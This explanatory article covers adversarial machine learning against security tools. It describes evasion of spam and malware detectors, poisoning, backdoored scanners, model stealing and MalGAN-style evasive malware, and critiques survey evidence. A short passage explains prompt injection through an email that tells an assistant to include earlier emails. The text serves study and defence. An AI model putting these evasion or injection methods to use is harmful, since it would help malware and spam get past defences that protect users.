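# Adversarial machine learning in cyber attacks and the case for unified detection and mitigation

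## How attackers can deceive security tools that learn from data

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deceive, corrupt or copy machine-learning models, and how to prevent it. It matters to computer security because many security products now use such models. Antivirus scanners use them to recognise malicious programs (malware), network monitors use them to detect intrusions, and mail services use them to filter spam and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Attackers therefore have a reason to study the models that could block their malware or messages. Researchers disagree about how closely defenders should link detecting attacks to mitigation, which means limiting the harm through measures such as hardening the model or isolating an affected machine.

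Most published attacks concern image recognition, which has few real adversaries. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, find this odd because a ransomware developer makes money only if the program evades the scanner. One reason they give for the imbalance is that attacks on security tools are harder to carry out from end to end. Attacks on security tools nevertheless came first. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace attacks on spam filters to 2004, nine years before the work on image classifiers that led to the field's growth.

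### From a file or message to a verdict

A learned detector is a security tool that uses a trained model to separate malicious files, traffic or messages from harmless ones. Software first turns each item into a list of numbers, called features. The model combines the features into a score, and the tool flags any item that scores above a threshold.

The best-known public example for malware is *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), which took eight groups of features from each of 1.1 million Windows programs. The features include the file's size, the outside functions it calls, the layout of its sections, how often each byte value occurs, and counts of text that looks like a web address or a file path. The scanner reads these without running the program, so it can stop malware before it does anything, but the model has no data on what the program does when it runs. The baseline model is a large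 set of decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, and the trees' outputs add up to the score.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes EMBER as still widely used and repeats the figures for its original model. The model caught over 98.2% of the malware when the threshold was set so that fewer than 1% of harmless files raised an alarm, and over 92.99% when false alarms were held below 0.1%. On a network that scans a million harmless files, the stricter threshold reduces false alarms from up to 10,000 to up to 1,000, but the model misses about five more malicious programs in every hundred.

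The current version, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), is harder. It contains 3.2 million files in six formats, each described by 2,568 numbers. The paper's detector caught 94.48% of malware at a 1% false-alarm rate. *EMBER2024* also sets aside 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged at first. On a measure where 1 means a perfect ranking of malicious files above harmless ones, the detector scored 0.8992 for malware from families absent from its training data and only 0.5722 for these overlooked files. Scores on this measure fall when malicious files are scarcer, but there were more overlooked files than files from the unseen families, so the lower score means the overlooked files were harder to recognise. The scores do not show whether the makers of these files were trying to evade a learned model.

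A network intrusion detection system, which watches traffic for signs of attack, follows the same steps with features such as the size and timing of packets. Researchers were trying machine learning on that task by 1999, according to *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025). Phishing detectors may score the wording of a message, the address it links to or the look of the linked page. The detector in Google's Chrome browser reports millions of phishing attacks a week and now includes an image classifier. In the tests in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, altered pages evaded that classifier completely and still looked right to a person.

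### A spam filter in four words

Spam filters show the arithmetic most plainly. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains how that program works: every rule that fits a message contributes its score, and a total at or above the threshold, 5.0 by default, makes the message spam. A learned linear filter does the same sum with weights that come from data:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i appears in the message and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the weight of that word. In the common "naive Bayes" filter, the weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, so it is positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. With natural logarithms, a word about seven times as common in spam as in legitimate mail has a weight of 2.0, and a word about twice as common in legitimate mail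 as in spam has a weight of −0.8.

Take a filter that flags scores above 2.5, and a message with two suspicious words. The spammer adds two ordinary ones.

| Word in the message | Weight | Score so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicious word | +2.0 | 2.0 | |
| Second suspicious word | +1.5 | 3.5 | Flagged |
| First added ordinary word | −0.8 | 2.7 | Still flagged |
| Second added ordinary word | −0.7 | 2.0 | Passes |

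In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input so that a trained detector classifies it as harmless, even though the harmful content remains the same. The attacker does not break into the detector or alter it, and the detector still performs its calculation correctly.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) generalized the spammer's problem in *Adversarial Classification*. Every flagged message has a gap (1.0 in the example) between its score and the threshold. Each change to the message closes part of the gap at some cost to the sender. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that closes the gap, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. Delivery is worth nothing if the changes leave the message too padded or garbled to sell anything.

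Real filters spread the weight over far more words. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on half a million Hotmail messages, with nearly 290,000 features, and scaled the weights so that the typical blocked message lay 1 above the threshold, the same gap as in the example. The average negative weight was about −0.02, so adding two words was not enough. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers had already used so many of them. Words common in news reports or online discussion but rare in spam worked much better. With the best list for each filter, about 112 words got half of the blocked spam past one filter, and about 149 got half past the other. When the attacker could send test messages and see whether they were blocked, 30 words were enough.

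Those results come from filters that were allowed to flag 10% of legitimate mail, a generous setting. The filters were more vulnerable in a brief trial at 5%. Frequent retraining helped the defender in Lowd and Meek's early tests.

### Poisoning, model stealing and prompt injection

Attackers can also exploit retraining through a poisoning attack, in which they corrupt the data a model learns from so that it later makes errors that suit them. Suppose spammers pad their messages with the same two ordinary words, users report the messages, and the next round of training moves the words' weights from −0.8 and −0.7 to +0.4 and +0.3. A genuine message that contains both words and the first suspicious one used to score 0.5, but now it scores 2.7 and goes to the spam folder. The padding no longer helps spam evade the filter, but the filter now blocks some genuine mail, which may lead users to switch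 it off.

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports two tests of this kind with common words. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other because the filter had begun to flag too much legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning of spam classifiers to 2008, but the Virus Bulletin article seems to describe it two years earlier.

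Their taxonomy separates poisoning that degrades a model for everyone, as in the spam tests, from poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs. A backdoor requires more access, because the attacker must plant a pattern in the training data and later add the same pattern to the input that is meant to evade detection. A malware scanner with a backdoor could perform normally on every test its owner runs and still let through any file that contains the pattern.

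Model stealing, which NIST calls model extraction, means reconstructing a model from its outputs. The attacker submits many inputs, records the verdicts and trains a copy to reproduce them. The copy may have commercial value, but an intruder can use it to test any number of inputs without alerting the owner of the original. Schröer and colleagues cite researchers who built a substitute for Kaspersky's malware detector from its labels and then used the substitute to develop evasive malware.

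Prompt injection is newer and applies only to language models. The attacker places text in material the model will read, such as an email or a document footer, intending the model to obey it as an instruction. A linear spam filter is immune because it counts words and follows no instructions. A language model that sorts suspicious mail receives both its operator's instructions and the suspect message as text, and may not keep them apart. In an example from Schröer and colleagues, an email assistant is told to summarise a message, and the message asks it to include earlier emails as well.

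They distinguish this from jailbreaking, in which a prompt gets a model to break its explicit safety rules. An injected instruction need not break any rule. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), however, count jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. *Securing AI Systems*, their guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts known attacks by technique into eleven types, including evasion, data poisoning, model extraction and prompt injection. Others, such as attacks that run up a model's computing costs or corrupt its memory chips, have less to do with getting past a detector.

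### What the attacker knows

A filter is easier to fool when the attacker can see more of it. A white-box attack assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Against the linear filter, the attacker reads the list of weights and chooses the most negative ones. Against a neural network, the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the change in the score for a small change in each feature, and moves the features in the direction that lowers the score fastest. In a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights. Few outsiders have this much access to a commercial product, but Vassilev and colleagues justify studying white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case.

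In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and may be able only to submit inputs and observe the answers. If the answers include the score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by moving one feature slightly up and slightly down and comparing the two scores. If the answer is only "blocked" or "delivered", the attacker has to search for inputs close to the threshold, where a small change reverses the verdict. The main burden is the number of queries, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Rosenberg and colleagues classify attacks that use scores as gray-box, a middle category, while NIST counts them as black-box.

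An attacker who cannot query the target may still try a transfer attack, which uses inputs designed to fool one model against another. The attacker usually trains a substitute model, crafts inputs using full knowledge of it, and sends them to the target. This works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. Its success depends on the target's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) notes that adversarial malware made on one model can also evade another.

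### Numbers and real files

Adding a word to an email changes exactly one feature of the linear filter and leaves a valid email. With most security data, it is harder to change a single feature and keep the object valid. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) give the standard account of this difficulty in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space consists of real objects, such as programs, messages or network traffic, and the feature space consists of the numbers that the model receives. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a feature vector x = φ(z).

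An attack in feature space looks for a change δ to the feature vector x that makes the model misclassify x + δ. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) notes that this step is easy for Android malware because it only alters numeric values. The attacker still needs an actual program z′ whose features are close to x + δ, and the feature mapping φ usually has no inverse that would produce one. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) adds that φ is usually not differentiable either, which makes it hard to use gradients to work out how to change the file.

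EMBER's software, for example, sorts the names of all imported functions into 1,024 numbered bins. Different functions can share a bin, so knowing that the number in a certain bin should rise does not tell the attacker which function to add. Any addition also makes the file longer and shifts its byte counts. These unintended changes, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, may push the score back up.

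They then set out four constraints on a realistic attack, which the spam example can illustrate. The attacker can make only certain changes; a spammer can add words but cannot rewrite what the receiving server records. The altered object must keep its meaning or function, so the message must still make its offer. It must also look plausible to a person who inspects it. Finally, the attacker's changes must survive any processing before the model, such as the removal of white text on a white background.

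Attackers who alter malware to evade detection must keep it working. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a program that calls Windows to write a file. If an attacker replaces that call with one that reads a file, the program does something else or crashes. Altered network packets must likewise remain valid, which further limits an attacker's options. Pierazzi and colleagues showed that attacks are still possible under these constraints. Using a collection of 170,000 Android apps, they automatically transplanted code between programs and evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app. But they also found that only about 40 of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years dealt with malware. Many of those 40 tested attacks only on the numerical features that represent a program, so their success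 rates are weak evidence of how the attacks would fare against a working scanner.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Virus Bulletin describes one countermeasure to padding, which is to ignore common words when scoring. In the worked example, this removes the −0.8 and the −0.7, so the padded message scores 3.5 again and the filter catches it. A spammer who knows about the change will stop padding and misspell the second suspicious word instead. A reader still understands the word, but the filter no longer recognises it, so the message loses that word's 1.5 points and passes with a score of 2.0.

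This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. If the defender had tested the new filter only against padded messages, the test would have shown complete success. Dalvi and colleagues describe the same sequence in practice. Spammers inserted innocent words and broke up telltale ones with punctuation, then turned to new tricks once filters had caught up. Dalvi and colleagues' remedy was to train a filter on the assumption that the spammer will respond in the lowest-cost way. It greatly outperformed an ordinary filter in their experiments, but it relies on each side knowing the other's costs, which they concede is unlikely in practice. A related method, adversarial training, needs no cost estimates and trains the model on attacked examples with their correct labels.

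### Adversarial machine learning and offensive AI

The attacks described so far do not require the attacker to use AI. Attacks on models and the use of AI in attacks are separate subjects with similar names, and surveys often conflate them. Schröer and colleagues use "adversarial AI" to mean adversarial machine learning, where the model is the target, and "offensive AI" to mean the use of AI to violate the security or privacy of any target, whether or not that target uses AI. The two overlap, and the article sorts the possibilities into five cases, C1 to C5.

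| Case | Target | Means | Example | Adversarial machine learning? | Offensive AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The software around a model | Ordinary hacking | A flaw in the TensorFlow library | No | No |
| C2 | The model | Simple algorithms or rules of thumb | Misspelt words that get past a spam filter | Yes | No |
| C3 | The model | AI | MalGAN, which generates evasive malware | Yes | Yes |
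| C4 | The software around a model | AI | DeepExploit, which finds and exploits weaknesses | No | Yes |
| C5 | People or any other system | AI | Phishing emails written by a language model | No | Yes |

Adversarial machine learning strengthens a cyber attack mainly in C3, where an attacker uses AI against a defender's AI. The article's example is MalGAN, a generative adversarial network. In such a system, one neural network produces samples, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. MalGAN uses this competition to produce malware samples that detectors classify as harmless. A defender can also train a detector on these samples, so Schröer and colleagues insist that the term "attacker" does not imply a criminal. C3 also includes security staff who test their own products with such tools.

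C5 covers much of what newspapers call AI-powered crime. A fluent phishing email written by a language model is offensive AI, but if it deceives only the person who reads it, the attacker hasn't fooled a model. If the sender has a model reword the email until it gets through the mail filter, the attack moves into C3.

The four-word spam example belongs in C2 because a person with a list of ordinary words can carry it out. Hand-written prompt injections belong there too. The boundary between C2 and C3 therefore depends on the attacker's tools, and since the defender receives only the finished message, they often cannot tell whether an attack is C2 or C3.

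## What published surveys report about the threat

Surveys collect and sort the published studies on a subject. They can show what researchers have tried and what they have neglected, but they usually add no attacks or measurements of their own, so they are only as reliable as the studies they cover. Surveys of AI and cyber attacks also differ in scope. Some include only attacks on models, some include only attackers who use AI, and several include both under a single name.

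### The early surveys

Kaloudi and Li, in *The AI-Based Cyber Threat Landscape*, asked how the malicious use of AI would change cyber attacks. They searched Google Scholar by hand, kept six studies in which the attacker's software learns how to attack, and found five more by following references and citations. They sort the 11 cases, all research examples from 2016 to 2019, into five groups: advanced malware, imitated voices, attacks on passwords, social bots and "adversarial training". In one case, a neural network trained on leaked passwords learned to guess others. In another, malware analyzed operating data from a supercomputer's cooling system so that it could disguise sabotage as an accidental failure.

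Kaloudi and Li left out what they call traditional adversarial machine learning, in which a person finds and exploits a model's weak points by hand. Yet three of their cases target learned detectors and so belong in C3 of Schröer and colleagues' scheme, AI used against AI. The three are MalGAN, DeepDGA (which invents domain names for malware to use) and DeepPhish (which generates phishing addresses). Kaloudi and Li's label "adversarial training" is also confusing, since the term normally means a defence and they use it for a class of attack. The class even includes DeepHack, a tool that learned to extract data from a website's database and did not have to deceive a detector.

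Kaloudi and Li's main criticism is that mitigation lags behind the threat. Nobody had yet built a defence against DeepHack or against DeepLocker, which is malware that stays hidden until it identifies its intended victim. They think measures such as multi-factor authentication and closer monitoring could not keep up with the speed of machine-generated attacks. They propose a framework that sets out the stages of an attack, its impact and the possible defences, and they illustrate it with a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid. The example shows how an analyst might use the framework, but it is not evidence that anyone could carry out such an attack.

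Rosenberg and colleagues surveyed attacks on security tools that use machine learning, whether or not the attacker uses AI. Their "unified taxonomy" describes attacks on malware scanners, spam filters, intrusion detectors and biometric systems in the same terms, so readers can see which attacks researchers have not tried. At the time, they found no backdoor or model-stealing attacks on security tools. Schröer and colleagues cite a copy of Kaspersky's detector, which is an example of the model stealing that the survey did not find.

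Rosenberg and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of the attacks they surveyed on network intrusion detectors and on cyber-physical systems (machinery under computer control) were end to end, meaning that the researchers altered real objects, such as network traffic, and not just the features derived from them. They conclude that attacks on features are possible but that real-life attacks, for example on a modern antivirus product, are challenging.

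Two other early surveys criticised the existing coverage. *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning in Network Security* (2019) identified nine earlier surveys that touched on its subject. It covered only attacks on security tools that use machine learning. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) found that most surveys focused on computer vision and that existing surveys covered only a small subset of the attacks on malware detectors.

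### Surveys since 2024

Kazimierczak, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI on the Cyber Kill Chain*, arranged the literature by the stages of an intrusion. The cyber kill chain, a model Lockheed Martin introduced in 2011, has seven stages, from reconnaissance through the delivery of malware to the attacker's final actions. The reviewers searched for papers from 2013 to 2023, examined 270 of the 2,859 results by hand and kept 62. From these they identified 19 tools for attackers and 27 for defenders. They concluded that AI helps attackers most in the early stages, when there is a lot of data to sift, and that current defences are not designed for such attacks.

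That conclusion partly reflects what researchers chose to study. Fourteen of the papers dealt with reconnaissance and ten with delivery, but only three with exploitation, when the attacker uses a weakness to gain access. The low number could mean that AI makes little difference at that stage, or that few researchers had studied it. The reviewers also thought that installing malware required decisions too complex for the AI of the time, but their judgement predates today's AI agents.

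Al Roken, Hacid and colleagues (2025) focus more on evasion in *On adversarial attack detection in the artificial intelligence era*. They describe adversarial attacks as cyber attacks subtly altered to escape intelligent detectors while still doing harm, and they review ways to detect previously unseen attacks of this kind. They attribute the rise of complex attacks, with adversarial ones as the prime example, to criminals' use of AI tools. But attackers can evade detection without AI, as the spam example showed.

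A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack uses many machines to overwhelm a website or network. In *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI*, Apostu, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) survey how AI can recognise and block these attacks. They have since extended the survey to papers from 2026. A DDoS attack involves adversarial machine learning if the attacker shapes the traffic to get past a learned detector, which the survey discusses separately. An ordinary flood of traffic does not, because it exhausts the target's capacity and need not deceive a model.

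Apostu and colleagues report that detectors often score 99% on public datasets while DDoS attacks remain very effective in practice. They blame overfitting, meaning that the models have learned the peculiarities of those datasets. That is plausible, but a flood can also fill a network connection after a detector has recognised it, so weak mitigation may contribute as much to the continuing damage as weak detection does.

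Erukude, Marella and Veluru (2026), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats*, cover the widest range of threats, which they divide into deepfakes, adversarial attacks on models, automated malware, and AI-powered social engineering (manipulating people into handing over money or access). They say they reviewed more than 70 publications, but their reference list has 33 entries.

Chizari, Alam and colleagues (2026) used a more formal method in *A Tri-Axis Systematic Literature Review of AI-Powered Cyber Defense*. They began with 1,960 records, removed duplicates and unsuitable publications, screened titles and abstracts, and read the remaining papers in full. This left 99 studies, published between 2019 and 2025, with 312 distinct attack labels and 96 datasets. They matched each label to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques. The studies are about using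 machine learning to defend computers, so the review is indirectly relevant to adversarial machine learning, because it shows what researchers have tested machine-learning detectors on.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) cover attacks on models in every field. They found 437 possible sources and ended with 253 references. They arrange attacks and defences by the stage of a model's life, from data collection to deployment, and link them to industry standards. They concede that research on images and language shaped their taxonomy. Their five case studies cover self-driving cars, medicine, finance, language processing and internet-connected devices, and none is devoted to malware scanners.

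### What the surveys find missing

| Survey | What the authors find missing | What they offer or recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Kaloudi and Li | Adequate mitigation of attacks that use AI | A framework of attack stages, impacts and defences |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | A measure of robustness; defences that withstand unfamiliar attacks and informed attackers | A common taxonomy; proactive testing |
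| Kazimierczak and colleagues | Ways to detect attackers' data gathering; protection of training data; studies that combine AI methods | Further research at each stage |
| Al Roken and colleagues | Traditional defences that can detect and mitigate hidden attacks | A review of detection methods and directions for research |
| Apostu and colleagues | Joint coverage of all DDoS types; AI-based mitigation; better datasets | One framework for detection and mitigation |
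| Erukude and colleagues | A standard approach to defence; any universal defence against adversarial attacks | Layered defences; a shared testing platform |
| Chizari and colleagues | Studies of later attack stages; wider use of industrial and insider-threat data; tests on several datasets | Joint analysis of attacks, methods and datasets |
| Tekeste and colleagues | Guaranteed robustness for language processing; answers to new threats in generative AI | A taxonomy tied to industry standards |

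One problem with benchmarks is that researchers have no agreed way to measure how robust a detector is. With images, they often measure the smallest change that fools the model, assuming that a model is safer if the attacker has to change more. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for programs, because an attacker can add any amount of text to a file without the user noticing, while a small change elsewhere may stop the program from working. A useful measure would include how hard each feature is to change, but the only guide to that is expert opinion.

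The other problem is the data. Erukude and colleagues want a standard test set-up based on public data. Intrusion detection researchers already share public datasets, but Chizari and colleagues find that the field relies too heavily on three of them: CSE-CIC-IDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD. They criticise such datasets for outdated traffic and poor coverage of modern techniques, and researchers for testing on only one. More sharing would not fix these problems; researchers would need newer data and tests in which a detector trained on one dataset has to work on another.

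Apostu and colleagues cover mitigation most specifically. They find that the general surveys of machine learning against DDoS attacks deal only with detection. In practice, people often mitigate an attack by writing firewall rules by hand while it is in progress. Research on using AI for this step consists mainly of decision trees and a few special cases, although researchers have recently begun to generate the rules with language models. The survey also examines how long it takes to detect and then block an attack, which matters because an accurate detector is of limited use if the block comes too late.

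Kazimierczak and colleagues found a less uniform gap in defences. They found no defence against malware that studies its surroundings before deciding whether to act, but they did find tools to counter most of the attack methods used at the stage where attackers control infected machines remotely. Even the surveys' own evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that mitigation is missing.

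Chizari and colleagues required "mitigate" or "mitigation" in their search, and one of their research questions was which methods mitigate attacks. But they also accepted studies that only detect or classify attacks. Counting all 99 studies as work on mitigation, in the sense of limiting harm, would therefore overstate how much such work exists.

Apostu and colleagues come closest to making the case for a unified framework. They call the literature fragmented and present a single scheme covering DDoS attack types, datasets, detection and mitigation. Kaloudi and Li also place detection and response in one framework, though they say no single tool will be enough. In the surveys by Rosenberg and colleagues and by Chizari and colleagues, "unified" describes a way of classifying research. Chizari and colleagues cross-reference papers to bring scattered research together.

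Erukude and colleagues regret the lack of a standard approach but recommend layered defences suited to each context, which fits poorly with a single design for all contexts. Kazimierczak and colleagues call only for research on combining several AI methods at the delivery stage. Even the framework of Apostu and colleagues only organises published work. It supports the claim that researchers have tended to study detection and mitigation separately, but does not show whether a combined system would stop more attacks.

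### Attacks on models, deepfakes and scams under one heading

Several of these surveys group attacks that deceive a model with attacks that deceive a person. Kazimierczak and colleagues use "adversarial AI" for any AI that helps an attacker. Their examples include two attacks that are adversarial machine learning in the strict sense. In one, GAPGAN altered malware so that MalConv, a well-known detector, missed all of it. The other targeted an intrusion detector already trained on adversarial examples, and succeeded 96% of the time with all the sensitive features available and 41% without the top three.

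The same review covers deepfakes and a model that recovered typed passwords with 96% accuracy by distinguishing real keystrokes from decoys. That figure is unrelated to the earlier 96%, which measures how often a detector failed. The review also describes an experiment in which altered inputs fooled an online classifier of handwritten digits 84% of the time. The experiment showed that attacks can transfer between models, but it did not involve a security product.

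*A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (Girhepuje, Verma and Raina, 2024) uses "offensive AI" for both attacks against AI and attacks that use it, though it keeps the two in separate branches. Its discussion of trojanised models, meaning machine-learning models with hidden harmful behaviour, cites Zeus and its estimated 3.6 million infected computers. Zeus was ordinary malware that hid inside apparently harmless files, so this figure does not indicate how often attackers tamper with models.

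Erukude and colleagues' survey mixes AI-assisted fraud with adversarial attacks on models, which affects how strong the evidence appears. It describes criminals using a cloned voice or a faked video to deceive employees and take $243,000 from a British energy firm in 2019, $35 million through a bank manager in 2020, and $25 million from a multinational's Hong Kong office in 2024. For adversarial attacks on models, the column of real-world incidents lists only "adversarial image classification errors" and the evasion of models in connected vehicles, with no date, place or victim. The frauds are good evidence that AI can help criminals deceive people, but they provide no evidence that criminals are evading learned detectors.

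### Incidents, experiments and repeated claims

The clearest example of weak evidence is WannaCry, the ransomware that infected more than 300,000 systems in over 150 countries in 2017. Erukude and colleagues discuss it in their survey under "Recent Automated or Generated Malware Cases" and list it under automated malware generation in their table of AI-driven threats, but their account of it doesn't mention AI. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it spread through a weakness known as EternalBlue. This kind of automated spread doesn't require AI, and AI did not create the worm.

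The same applies to their other detailed case, the 2022 ransomware attack on the AIIMS hospital in Delhi. By their account, it spread because the hospital had not separated the parts of its network effectively, a failure of ordinary security. According to Kaloudi and Li, however, the researchers behind DeepLocker did use WannaCry as the hidden payload of their experimental malware. A neural network controlled when the ransomware was released but was not used to write it.

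Some of these problems stem from the survey's references. Nine of the 33 entries in Erukude and colleagues' list are research papers, technical reports or theses, and the survey's first author wrote or co-wrote three of those. Most of the others are company web pages and news articles. Company pages can be reasonable sources for an incident, since victims rarely publish research papers, but they are weaker evidence that a whole class of attacks is growing, especially when the company sells protection against it. Some of the content was also out of date on publication. The survey appeared in January 2026 but refers to the EU's AI Act as a draft and to NIST's recommendations as expected in 2024.

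Repetition can also make the evidence look larger than it is. The Hong Kong fraud was one crime, but it appears in two of the survey's tables and again in its text. Different surveys also describe the same work, so two that agree may be relying on the same experiments. Kaloudi and Li describe the malware for the supercomputer's cooling system and the use of competing neural networks to invent domain names for malware. Kazimierczak and colleagues describe both as well. They discuss the cooling-system malware under two separate stages of an attack, and they take a list of 32 offensive AI tools from an earlier survey.

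Even Rosenberg and colleagues, who are careful about realism, offer little evidence for their claim that attackers have already used adversarial methods "in the wild" against neural networks that scan files. Their only source is "Cylance, I Kill You!", a July 2019 web post from the security firm Skylight Cyber. Such a post can show that a commercial product is vulnerable, but only evidence from actual attacks could show that criminals exploited the weakness.

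Nearly all the evidence about attacks on models in these surveys comes from laboratory work, in which researchers have deceived malware scanners, intrusion detectors and phishing detectors, in some cases with altered files that still worked. Kazimierczak and colleagues say that most of the papers they reviewed include an implementation, though some are purely theoretical and hard to apply to real systems. Two reviewers screened the search results independently, and when annotators disagreed about how to classify a paper, they reviewed it again until they all agreed. They did not measure how often they initially disagreed, so a reader cannot tell how much the categories depended on judgement.

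The surveys are most reliable when they count the research itself, and Chizari and colleagues offer the best evidence of this kind. Denial of service appears in 30 of their 99 studies, while SQL injection and cross-site scripting, two common attacks on websites, appear in 26 each. Chizari and colleagues also group the labels by the attacker's goal. Impact, which includes knocking a service offline, accounts for 14.55% of the labels, while persistence (keeping access to a system) accounts for only 3.43% and gaining higher privileges for 2.63%. They warn against treating these figures as representative of real intrusions. Floods and scans are easy to simulate and common in public datasets, while an intruder's covert activity inside a network is harder to reproduce.

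Their method probably strengthens that pattern. When a paper referred only to "network intrusion detection", they took its attack labels from the dataset it used. Slowloris, a specific way of tying up a web server, appears in 20 papers, but some of those researchers may only have used a dataset that contained it. The first author also did the initial screening and coding alone. Neither point undermines the main finding, since researchers who rely on a few datasets will mostly test their detectors on the attacks in them. None of the ten most common labels refers to an attack on a model, including "backdoor", which here means a hidden way into a computer.

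## The case that adversarial machine learning makes cyber attacks stronger

Malware authors disguised their programs long before detectors used machine learning. They compressed or encrypted the code and rebuilt the file until scanners stopped flagging it, which took skill and patience. People who think adversarial machine learning makes attacks stronger argue that it automates this work. A computer can search for changes that evade detection, repeat the search for thousands of files with little extra effort, and produce results that also work against products the attacker has never studied. The best evidence comes from researchers, some of whom tested products in everyday use. It concerns malware, and attacks on intrusion detectors face different constraints.

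### Malware evasion as an optimisation problem

Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, put the problem in a general form. The attacker starts with a program z and a set of changes that should leave its behaviour alone, such as adding material that the program never uses. Let δ stand for the attacker's choice among these changes, and h(z, δ) for the altered program. As before, φ turns a program into features, and s is the detector's score. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

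minimise s(φ(h(z, δ))) subject to c(δ) ≤ B

Here c(δ) is the size of the changes, for example the number of bytes added or altered, and B is the largest size the attacker will accept. The attack succeeds if the score falls below the detector's threshold. Demetrio and colleagues write the same problem as maximising the detector's error, which for a malicious file means lowering the file's score.

Here δ is a change to the file itself, not to its features, so the attacker never has to run the feature mapping backwards.

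The difficulty is the number of possible combinations. An attacker who may use two of 50 possible additions has 1,225 pairs to choose from, and a computer could try them all. If the attacker may use ten, there are more than ten billion combinations. The effects also don't add up, since an addition that does nothing alone may sharply lower the score when combined with another. Attack methods differ mainly in how they avoid trying every combination.

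Preserving the program's behaviour is also harder than the formula suggests. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, used only changes that were supposed to be safe, but two of the ten evasive files they ran did not work properly. *Tarallo* (2025) describes an attack on detectors that monitor a program as it runs. The researchers ran the original and altered malware five times each and found the same behaviour in 89% of cases, though some differences may have been chance variation between runs. Many studies don't check whether the altered malware behaves the same, so a published evasion rate is often an upper limit on the rate for malware that still works.

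### Searching with gradients

If the model's score varies smoothly, a white-box attacker can follow the gradient, recalculating the gradient after each round of changes. Demetrio and colleagues did this to neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, and their altered malware cut the networks' detection rates within 5 to 20 rounds.

An attack that always succeeds on a small dataset may be much weaker on a realistic one. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) tested a dozen attacks on one neural network design, trained on two collections of Android apps. On the smaller collection, which had 398 apps, several gradient attacks evaded the network every time. On the larger one, which had more than 120,000, the best attack succeeded 33% of the time.

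EMBER's baseline model uses decision trees, which have no useful gradient because their score stays flat until a feature crosses a cut-off and then jumps. Demetrio and colleagues attacked a model of this kind with a genetic algorithm, which produces a batch of variants, keeps the ones with the lowest scores and combines them to make the next batch. They made the variants by adding material from harmless programs, much as a spammer adds ordinary words to a message. The attack needed between 10 and 500 queries, compared with tens of thousands for other leading black-box methods, but it made files about 700 kilobytes larger on average.

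### MalGAN and later tests

A gradient or genetic search starts over with each file. MalGAN, which Hu and Tan (2017) introduced in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, trains a neural network to choose the additions, and the attacker can reuse that network on other files. The attacker knows which features the target detector uses and can submit programs to it, but knows nothing else about it.

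In each training cycle, the generator network takes the list of Windows functions that a malicious program calls and proposes functions to add. It also takes random numbers, which let it produce many different versions of one program. The attacker has the target detector classify the modified programs and a batch of harmless ones, then trains a substitute network to reproduce those classifications. Because the attacker has full access to the substitute, they can compute its gradient and use it to adjust the generator's weights to lower the substitute's malware score. As the substitute comes to resemble the target, programs that evade one tend to evade the other.

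The generator may add functions but never remove them, because removing one could break the program. If m is the original list, with a 1 for each function the program calls and a 0 for each one it doesn't, and o is the generator's proposal, the altered list is

m′ = m OR o

so that every 1 in m survives.

Hu and Tan tested MalGAN against six kinds of detector, using 180,000 programs, each described by 160 functions. The detectors caught at least 92% of the unaltered test malware and at most 0.2% of the versions MalGAN had altered. When MalGAN and the detector learned from different collections of programs, no detector caught more than about 2% of the altered test malware. As a countermeasure, Hu and Tan retrained one detector on the altered examples, and it then caught all of them. After they retrained MalGAN, the detector caught none. They repeated these two steps ten times with the same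 result, and concluded that detectors based on machine learning could hardly work under such conditions.

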